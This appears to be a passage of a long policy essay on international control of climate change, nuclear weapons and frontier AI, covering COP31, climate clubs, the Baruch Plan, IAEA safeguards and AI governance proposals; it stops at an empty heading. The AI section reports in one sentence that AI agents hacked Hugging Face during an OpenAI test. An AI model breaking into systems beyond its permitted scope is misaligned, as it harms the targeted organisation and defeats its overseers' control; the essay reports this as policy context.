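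The yearly conference of the UN climate treaties, COP31, took place in Antalya in November 2026 and ended two days late with no overall agreement. The draft "Antalya Pact" reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and aimed to raise electricity to 35 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035, but it did not mention a transition away from fossil fuels (Das, *COP31 ends with no major deal*, 2026). The European Union, the United Kingdom, Panama and others rejected it as too weak (allAfrica, *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft*, 2026).

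Chatterjee and Kung (2026) give an opposing account in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for an advocacy network critical of the EU. They say that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak funding promises, and that more than 100 opposed the fossil fuel language the EU wanted.

*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the conference agreed on 36 lesser items, including climate finance and adaptation. No country's emissions target depended on the final pact, so its collapse had little direct effect. But members of the climate treaties have never agreed on a voting rule, so every substantive decision needs consensus, and either camp could block the text in Antalya. Even the Montreal Protocol's voting rule would probably not have broken the deadlock, because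 it requires majorities among both rich and poor members, and the dispute was largely between those two groups.

### Was it the treaty or cheaper technology?

The effect of the Paris Agreement is hard to measure because almost every country belongs to it, which leaves no comparable group of outsiders. Membership alone explains little about changes in emissions, since researchers expect fossil emissions in 2026 to fall by 1.3 per cent in the United States, which has left the agreement, and to rise by 4.4 per cent in India, which is still a member. The American fall comes mostly from burning less coal after a year of expensive gas.

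Cheaper clean energy has clearly done a great deal to limit emissions. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent during the 2010s, and solar and wind power have since grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts made at the time of the Paris Agreement. Global Carbon Budget credits solar, wind and electric vehicles with meeting two thirds of the growth in global energy demand. Half of the emissions that renewables and electric vehicles avoid are in China, whose government also wanted export industries, cleaner city air and less imported oil. When clean energy costs less, countries will do more to cut emissions for their own reasons, with or without a treaty.

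The fall in costs came partly from policy. German subsidies after 2000 created much of the early demand for solar panels, and Chinese factories then made them on an enormous scale. Both were well under way before 2015. National policies have continued to matter since. Annika Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) examined 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries over two decades and found 63 cases in which emissions fell sharply, usually where governments had combined several measures.

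UNEP says the Paris Agreement played a key role in lowering warming projections and spurring renewable energy, according to *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025). The agreement may have persuaded investors that governments would continue their climate policies, though nobody has shown how much of the improvement that explains. Cheaper technology probably deserves most of the credit for the 0.2 to 0.7°C improvement, and the agreement some of it.

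### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, William Nordhaus (2015) proposed a way to make countries want to join a more demanding agreement. Members would charge at least an agreed price for carbon dioxide, through a tax or tradable permits. They would also put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members, whatever its carbon content. Nordhaus preferred this to a charge on the carbon in imports because most of a country's emissions come from things it never exports, such as heating and local transport, so a charge on traded carbon would give it too little incentive to join.

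Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 regions. Without a tariff, no club survived, as the treaty model would predict. At a target carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2 per cent was enough to bring in every region. At $50 this took a higher tariff, and at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff left some regions outside.

An example with invented numbers explains the pattern. A country emits 500 million tonnes a year and sells $100 billion of goods to the club. For each $25 added to the carbon price, it cuts another 50 million tonnes. It makes the cheapest cuts first, so the average cut costs half the carbon price. Its exporters bear the whole tariff.

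| Carbon price | Emissions cut | Yearly cost of joining | Tariff above which joining pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $25 | 50 million tonnes | $0.6 billion | 0.6% |
| $50 | 100 million tonnes | $2.5 billion | 2.5% |
| $100 | 200 million tonnes | $10 billion | 10% |

Doubling the carbon price quadruples the cost of joining, because the country cuts emissions by twice as much, at twice the average cost per ton. The necessary tariff therefore quadruples.

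The threat of a tariff is also more credible than a threat to abandon a treaty. A moderate tariff forces outsiders to accept lower prices for their exports, so the members gain from imposing it, but only if the outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus wanted governments to change trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation, but they would have to negotiate that change before there was a club to press them.

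The carbon price is a bigger difficulty. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from one tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190. A club aiming for a price near that would be well outside the range in which Nordhaus's tariffs worked easily.

### The European Union's border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is the closest thing to a climate club in operation. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge on the emissions from making them, at the price EU producers pay for permits. If the producer has already paid a carbon price at home, the importer can deduct it.

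The charge starts low because the EU still gives its own producers in these industries many free permits, and importers get an equivalent discount. Suppose an efficient European mill gets free permits for 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and a foreign mill emits 2 tonnes. In 2026 the discount covers 97.5 per cent of the 1.4 tonnes, so the importer pays for about 0.64 tonnes, or €48 per tonne of steel at a permit price of €75. By 2034 the discount will be gone, and at the same permit price the importer would pay €150.

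It is too early to measure the results. Under rules the EU amended in 2025, importers only start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027. The amendments also exempted about 90 per cent of importers, all of them small, but kept about 99 per cent of the emissions within the scheme. The Asian Development Bank estimated in 2024 that the charge would reduce global emissions by less than 0.2 per cent compared with EU carbon pricing alone, because it covers few products and producers can send their cleanest output to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

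Some trading partners have responded to the EU's border charge by pricing carbon themselves, which lets them keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey passed a law in 2025 that provides for an emissions market, and the United Kingdom plans its own border charge from 2027. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, but it had been planning to do so for years, so the EU's charge was only part of the reason.

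Other partners have fought the charge. Russia opened a case against it at the World Trade Organization in May 2025, and the United States got the EU to promise to seek more flexibility for American firms. At COP31, many developing countries again complained about its effects, as Chatterjee and Kung report. Their complaints have some basis, since the UN's trade and development agency estimated in 2021 that a charge of $44 a tonne would lower developing countries' incomes by $5.9 billion a year and raise those of rich countries by $2.5 billion. The EU could address much of this by returning the revenue to poorer exporters, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund paid for replacing CFCs, but it has not firmly committed to doing so.

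### Who would control solar geoengineering?

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, most plausibly by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner (2018) estimated that a programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years, which dozens of governments could afford. The low cost creates what the economist Martin Weitzman called the "free driver" problem, the opposite of free riding. The country that wants the most cooling can set the temperature for everyone, including countries that would lose rainfall or prefer a warmer climate.

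No binding treaty deals specifically with a geoengineering programme. In 2010 the members of the UN biodiversity convention agreed to discourage geoengineering that might harm wildlife, but the decision is not binding and the United States is not a member of the convention. In 2024 governments at the UN Environment Assembly could not agree to set up a group of experts on the subject.

Weitzman (2015) suggested that countries vote on the amount of cooling from solar geoengineering and increase it only with a supermajority, which would protect the countries most worried about too much cooling. Satellites could detect a large programme, so a world authority could easily find out who broke the rule, but it would find it much harder to stop a great power from doing so.

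Frank Biermann and colleagues (2022) reject this approach and call for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering, because they think no institution could control it fairly. The authority could also collapse. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so if this happened after decades of cooling and nobody took over, most of the warming they had masked would return within a decade or so, faster than any warming people have yet had to adapt to.

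### What a world government could add

A world government could charge every polluter the same price for carbon. If it taxed firms directly, national governments could not opt out, and free riding by states would end as long as the tax was actually collected. A common price is also the cheapest way to make a given cut in emissions. If avoiding the last tonne costs $100 in one country and $10 in another, shifting one tonne of cuts from the first to the second saves $90. The world government could use part of the revenue to compensate those who lose.

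The European Union has shown on a smaller scale that this can work. Its members adopt climate laws by majority vote, and EU courts enforce them. By 2024, emissions from the power stations and factories in its carbon market were about half what they had been in 2005. Cheaper renewables also helped reduce these emissions. The EU had to give its poorer members extra permits to sell.

A central government does not guarantee a carbon price. The United States has never had a national one. Australia repealed its carbon tax in 2014, and Canada dropped its charge on consumer fuels in 2025. Voters who resist paying now for later benefits would also vote in a world federation.

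Countries would also still quarrel over who pays, probably with larger sums involved. A tax of $50 on every tonne emitted in 2025 would have raised about $2.9 trillion. If the authority shared this equally among everyone in the world, each person would receive about $360. An average American, responsible for about 17 tonnes, would pay $850 and lose roughly $490 overall, while an average Indian, responsible for about 3 tonnes, would gain roughly $210. The United States as a whole would pay nearly $170 billion a year more than it received, about fifty times the UN's regular budget. If each country kept what it collected instead, no money would cross borders, but an Indian family would pay the same tax per tonne as an American one out of a far smaller income.

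## Nuclear weapons and the attempt at international control

In June 1946 the United States proposed something close to international ownership of the world's uranium mines. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, asked its twelve members to create an International Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or manage every atomic activity that might endanger world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, and it would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world.

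Baruch took most of this from a report that a group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had drafted that spring. The group thought that inspection alone would fail, since the plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. International ownership makes detection much simpler because, if only the authority may run such a plant, any other plant is a violation, whatever its owner intends.

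Baruch added a demand for swift punishment. In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, so he wanted violators to have no protection from a Security Council veto. The plan was much weaker on correction. A Soviet scientific adviser expected the authority to be American in practice, and the plan did little to reassure him.

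### Who would disarm first

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons immediately and, within three months, destroy all existing ones, which only the United States had. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Under Baruch's plan, one of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system of control was working. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this sequence a hidden American veto, because the United States could collect the information and then withdraw. If the process had broken down after the survey, other countries would have revealed their deposits while the United States still had its bombs.

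| | United States | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baruch's order | Keeps its bombs and learns where Soviet uranium is | Has no bomb and has revealed its uranium |
| Gromyko's order | Has destroyed its bombs | Has promised not to build any |

Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had two advantages in bargaining, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted information on both before deciding whether to proceed.

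The United States and the Soviet Union could have made concessions at the same time, for example by halting American bomb production on the day Soviet mines opened to inspectors. But no timetable could have made them equal, because the United States would still have had people who had built a bomb, even after destroying its last one.

Baruch put most of his effort into ending the veto over punishment for violations, which mattered less. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. In December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

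### Could better terms have saved it?

The Soviet position on inspection softened. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's files in which his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested permanent international inspection. Stalin approved the idea in November 1946. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, so he may have expected to keep a veto over them.

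Neither the American nor the Soviet government much wanted an agreement on international control. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe, and they expected their monopoly to last for many years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

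Inspection itself was also dangerous, because inspectors thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet bomb plant would have learned where American bombers should strike. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have satisfied one side without alarming the other. They judge that there were more than enough causes for the failure, and that only very different circumstances could have prevented it, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough military equality between the two powers. Their sources are mostly American, but the Soviet cables support the same conclusion.

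Starting negotiations on international control earlier might have helped more than offering better terms. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to open talks with the Soviet Union before any country had a bomb, when none would have had to disarm first, but they refused.

### The bargain of 1968

By 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons, and governments settled for something more modest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has no monopoly on dangerous plants and mostly audits those of other owners. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, made its audits compulsory for members without nuclear weapons. The text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, contains three main commitments:

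- States without nuclear weapons will not acquire them, and will accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.
- All members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those with the technology will help the others.
- All members will negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. It sets no deadline for their disarmament and lets any of them block an amendment. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

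The Baruch Plan would have outlawed national uranium enrichment plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows them under inspection, so a government can lawfully gather most of what it needs for a bomb and then give notice that it is withdrawing from the treaty.

### How safeguards work

A government declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Inspectors then compare the accounts with what they can count, weigh and sample. For each period they calculate the material unaccounted for:

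opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

In theory, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be zero, but measurements are never perfect, so inspectors look for a gap too large for measurement error to explain. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved the material.

The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly enough for a first bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran (IAEA, 2025).

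Material accounting works better for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, than for plants that process material in bulk. Japan's plant at Rokkasho is designed to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used fuel. A standard error of 1 per cent in the yearly balance would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft from the accounts alone, with only a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the theft would have to be about 3.3 standard errors, or 260 kilograms. The IAEA therefore also relies on frequent stocktaking and on sensors inside the building at such plants.

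Secret sites are a bigger problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a secret bomb programme, partly at a site they regularly visited. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol. A country that adopts it also declares its uranium mines, nuclear research and production of key equipment, and lets inspectors into more places at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces to check for traces of undeclared uranium or plutonium.

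The protocol is voluntary. During 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 137 of these also had the protocol. The IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use for only 75 states. For most of the others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Even so, the system is far stronger than the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors and was secretly violated by the Soviet Union. Several proposals for an international AI agency use the IAEA as their model.

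### North Korea: caught but not stopped

When inspectors find a breach, the IAEA's 35-member board can report the country to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation. The inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times, so North Korea had probably made more than it admitted. In 1993 the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The Security Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

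The United States considered bombing North Korea's main reactor site but negotiated instead. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after the test.

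By 2025, independent researchers estimated that North Korea had around 50 nuclear warheads. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on the country. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* states that the agency is still ready to return to North Korea if asked.

Detection worked very well in North Korea, using only tiny samples. Enforcement failed because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul and because China did not want its neighbour to collapse. A world authority with its own army would have faced the same threat to Seoul.

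### Iran: bombed but not inspected

In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. The Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006, with Russian and Chinese support. In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and wider inspections in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, although the IAEA had found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which takes about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

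On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States soon joined in. By the IAEA's estimate, Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This stockpile contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since, or told them what happened to the enriched uranium, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Inspectors had planned to visit another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on the day the bombing began. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where that plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian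 enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the war the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear sites. In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. They have now gone about seventeen months without checking the enriched uranium, though the goal is to check it every month. The bombing probably set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium by years, but because of it the rest of the world no longer knows where the most dangerous material is.

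Other governments may conclude that leaving the treaty and building a bomb is safer than staying in, since North Korea did so and has not been attacked, while Iran stayed in and was bombed twice. However, a country that starts a weapons programme now would have to get through several years in which its enemies have strong reason to attack, probably without North Korea's artillery or a protector like China.

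### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In 2026, nine countries have them: the five the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Israel probably had its first bomb before the treaty opened for signature. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

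This is far better than Kennedy feared, but his figures are a poor baseline for judging what the treaty achieved, because he was arguing for arms control and describing what might happen without it. Warnings of that period also tended to be based on how many countries could build a bomb, and many of those countries had little wish to build one.

Alliances and American pressure stopped several of the most likely candidates from building nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had American protection. South Korea gave up its programme in the 1970s after the United States threatened to withdraw support. Taiwan had already ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it tried to develop a bomb, and gave up for good only in 1988, when a senior nuclear scientist defected and the United States made it close a reactor. The Soviet Union also helped in 1977, when it told the United States that South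 Africa was preparing a nuclear test site, and both countries pressed South Africa to abandon the test.

Statistical studies partly support both explanations. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber (2014) found that countries with a security guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to seek their own weapons. Countries with no interest in a bomb are the most likely to sign the treaty, which is the same problem Barrett raises about treaty compliance in general. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to account for this and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

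The treaty also has an easier task than a climate agreement. Many countries would rather go without a bomb as long as their neighbours do, which makes this a coordination problem more than a free-riding one. Inspectors can help a good deal by showing each side that the other is keeping its word. Argentina and Brazil gave up their rival nuclear programmes around 1990 and set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants.

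Alliances and pressure probably did more than the treaty in the hardest cases, but the treaty mattered more for the many countries that mainly wanted reassurance. Pressure and the treaty also worked together, since the United States could press an ally harder when the ally had promised not to build a bomb and inspectors had found something.

The treaty has done much less for disarmament. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mainly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow made agreements with each other.

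### The treaties at the end of 2026

The last of those agreements, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let each inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in decades.

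Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years or so to review it, and their last three conferences ended without an agreed document. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. In May 2026 the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. American delegates insisted on it, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

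Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that the three failed review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) all deadlocked over a single regional issue, and that reviews should not focus on such issues. A failed conference does not change any member's legal duties. But the reviews are the main occasion on which other countries can hold the nuclear powers to their promise to disarm, and Arms Control Today's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) describes the review process as becoming irrelevant.

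Doubts about American protection may do more harm, since that protection kept several allies from building bombs. In July 2025 Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and invited European partners to take part in its nuclear exercises, including by temporarily hosting French nuclear-capable aircraft. The French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons, so France can argue that it is keeping its promise not to transfer control of them. The arrangement may make Germany or Poland less likely to build a bomb, but France would have more warheads.

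### The bomb as an argument for a world state

Some writers of the 1940s, now known as nuclear one-worlders, would have expected all these treaties to fail. They reasoned that people accept a state's authority largely because it protects them, and that no state can protect its people from nuclear attack. They also believed that independent states would sooner or later fight, and that a major war would be nuclear. They concluded that states had to merge or perish. The American political theorist James Burnham, whose 1947 book Jebari and Adler cite, expected either the destruction of civilisation or a world empire with a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

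One difficulty was how to get there. Burnham proposed political subversion of the Soviet state and, if that failed, air strikes. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace, and a listener at one speech understood him to favour a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that such a war would have worked. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and poor information about targets. The Soviet army would probably have overrun much of Europe.

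The other difficulty is that the predicted war has not come. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that the bomb's main use would be to deter war. The absence of nuclear war since then is weaker evidence for his view than it seems, though many people think it has proved him right. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since the Soviet test of 1949, the chance of avoiding one until now would have been 46 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would have been about 10 per cent. The record is therefore evidence against a very high risk, but it is compatible with a risk of 1 per cent a year, which would mean a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war over the next century.

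Daniel Deudney rejects a top-down world state but agrees with the one-worlders that nuclear weapons have made anarchy too dangerous. As Jebari and Adler describe it, his alternative is to demobilise the weapons, separate the means of using them and slow the whole process down. States would keep some ability to deter an attack, but using the weapons would require the consent of several separate authorities.

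Russia, for example, could keep its warheads far from its missiles, in stores that opened only with several keys, some held by foreign officers. The United States would do the same. A president who wanted to launch an attack would have to persuade the foreign officers or break into the store, which would take time and alert everyone else. This arrangement would also avoid creating a world army that a tyrant could capture.

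Shared control has small precedents. British and American officers each held a key to the Thor missiles stationed in England around 1960, and Oppenheimer's group wanted to spread atomic plants among countries so that none could seize them all. But Britain and the United States were close allies. Between rivals, shared control would depend heavily on how the foreign officers behaved in a crisis. An attacker might gamble that its victim could not strike back if the officers were likely to refuse to use their keys, but officers who always agreed would restrain nobody. A government could also seize its own stores by force, so each side would need to be able to recover its weapons about as fast as the others.

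The order of steps would at least be easier to settle than it was in 1946. Russia and the United States now have arsenals of similar size, and each could lock away a hundred warheads on the same day. China has far fewer and would probably want the other two to make deep cuts before it locked away any.

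## Proposals for international control of artificial intelligence

Companies train the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, in data centres large enough to see from space, so governments could monitor training much as they monitor uranium plants. Controlling a model after training is far harder because the finished product is a computer file.

One argument for global rules on AI is that the harm crosses borders, as with the DNA printers. A model that helps its user break into computers or design a virus works equally well in any country where someone has the file. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI ran, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute.

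The other argument is that if a developer pauses to make its system safe, it may lose to a competitor that doesn't, and fear of losing can push both to take risks that neither wants.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) formalize this reasoning in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams, either companies or countries, compete to build a transformative AI. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. The first to finish wins. If the winner's system is unsafe, everyone gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

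Suppose two teams both know that one is 3 months ahead. Full precautions would take 12 months, and each month of precautions adds a twelfth to the chance that the system is safe. If e is 0.5, each team values the other's safe victory half as much as its own, and the leader can take up to 6 months of precautions without giving the rival a reason to race. To overtake it, the rival would have to take less than 3 months, so its chance of a safe victory would be at most 25 per cent and racing would be worth at most 0.25 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.25, because it gives the rival a 50 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5. If the leader took a seventh month, the rival could win with almost 4 months of precautions, and racing would be worth more to it than losing (0.33 against 0.29).

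In general, if the lead is a fraction d of the time that full precautions take, the chance of disaster is 1 − d/e, or zero if d is larger than e.

| Lead | Enmity (e) | Precautions the leader takes | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1 | 3 months | 75% |
| 3 months | 0.5 | 6 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 0.25 | 12 months | 0% |
| 1 month | 0.5 | 2 months | 83% |

A rule that made both teams take the full 12 months would remove the danger without changing who wins. When e is 0.5 and the lead is 3 months, the rule would double each team's expected payoff, from 0.5 to 1 for the leader and from 0.25 to 0.5 for the rival. But the rival could then win by secretly taking just under 9 months, which would raise its expected payoff to almost 0.75, so someone would have to check compliance and enforce the rule.

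Inspection could also make a race more dangerous if it revealed how close the race was without limiting it. Suppose that e is 1 and each of two teams' capabilities is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 12-month range. If both teams know where each stands, the chance of disaster averages 67 per cent. If neither knows even its own position, the chance is 50 per cent, because no team can tell how few precautions it needs to win. More competitors also increase the danger. With five teams that don't know any team's position, the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

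These numbers rest on the strong assumptions that the race happens once, the winner takes everything, and every team knows exactly how risky its system is. In reality several companies sell similar AI systems at the same time, so a company loses much less by coming second than it would in the model. Safety work doesn't always slow a developer down either, since customers want reliable products. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises a later model by Stafford and colleagues, in which closely matched rivals are also especially dangerous. In that model, investment in safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

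### Five designs

The least demanding proposal is a scientific panel. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, along with a Global Dialogue where governments discuss rules. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the panel released a preliminary report calling for guardrails. In September, after the Hugging Face hack, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling".

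A panel imposes no restrictions, so it needs no inspections or penalties, and its members give up very little. It may still help, because governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas in 1945 everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima. If developers underestimate the danger, a trusted panel could slow them down. But the teams in the race model already know how great the danger is and take the risk anyway.

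*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would work mainly through national regulators. The rules would apply to training runs above a computing threshold, usually 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company planning such a run would notify its government and argue that the run was acceptably safe. It would also report how it was using its data centres and share its test results. The government could halt an unlawful run and penalise the company. The agency would check that the government was doing its job and would eventually inspect data centres itself.

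Belfield expects compliance to cost companies little compared with training a model. The loss of secrecy is probably a greater drawback, because the same data centres may hold trade secrets and military work. The agency would also have little power over a government that refused to cooperate. The IAEA, on which it is based, had the same problem with North Korea.

Belfield proposes a treaty, the "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips. "Chips for Peace", a similar plan by Cullen O'Keefe, would also have members share the benefits of AI widely. A violator would keep its existing chips but get no new ones, and the chips it had would be outdated within a few years. Members would give up some freedom over their own laws, and exporting countries would lose sales.

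This resembles the trade ban that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed, but it works only on countries that need to import. Nobody could easily cut off the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and China is trying to reach the same position. The best Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier product, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few of them while China built up its own industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He thought the Chinese were probably many years behind. If so, the threat still has some force, but every restriction gives China another reason to catch up.

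A joint research project would replace competing developers with a single one. In Belfield's version, the United States and its allies would gradually move frontier training into shared, heavily guarded sites. Checking compliance would be simpler, as with the atomic plants in the Baruch Plan, because any large training run elsewhere would be a violation. Countries and companies that stayed out would not get the chips. Members would have to fund the project, and Belfield expects the data centre for a single training run at the 2030 frontier to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies would also lose their independent projects.

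Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase. China would probably distrust such a project much as the Soviet Union distrusted the Baruch Plan, and might race harder before that phase. A successful project might itself become a world government.

French President Emmanuel Macron suggested a different kind of joint project at the UN in September 2026. Countries would pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model, so that none became a "vassal" of the great powers (정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*). The project would make its members more independent, but it would not restrict anyone, and it could not recall an open model once people had downloaded it.

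The most demanding proposal is an agreement to slow or halt development. Aguirre wants every country to license AI companies and to stop work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. Each government would enforce these rules at home and bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from its market. Losing market access would put strong pressure on a company with customers abroad, but very little on a government's own military programme.

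Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a treaty meant to cover governments as well. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, and restrict research into more efficient methods. An international body would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022. Members would give up more capable AI and any medicines and economic growth it might have brought.

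It is much less clear what would happen to a great power that broke such a treaty. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) describe a deterrent, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that needs no world authority. A state would hold back from trying to dominate others with superintelligent AI because it would expect rivals to sabotage its data centres. But the rivals would have to judge correctly how close the state was to succeeding, and an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

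### What inspectors could count

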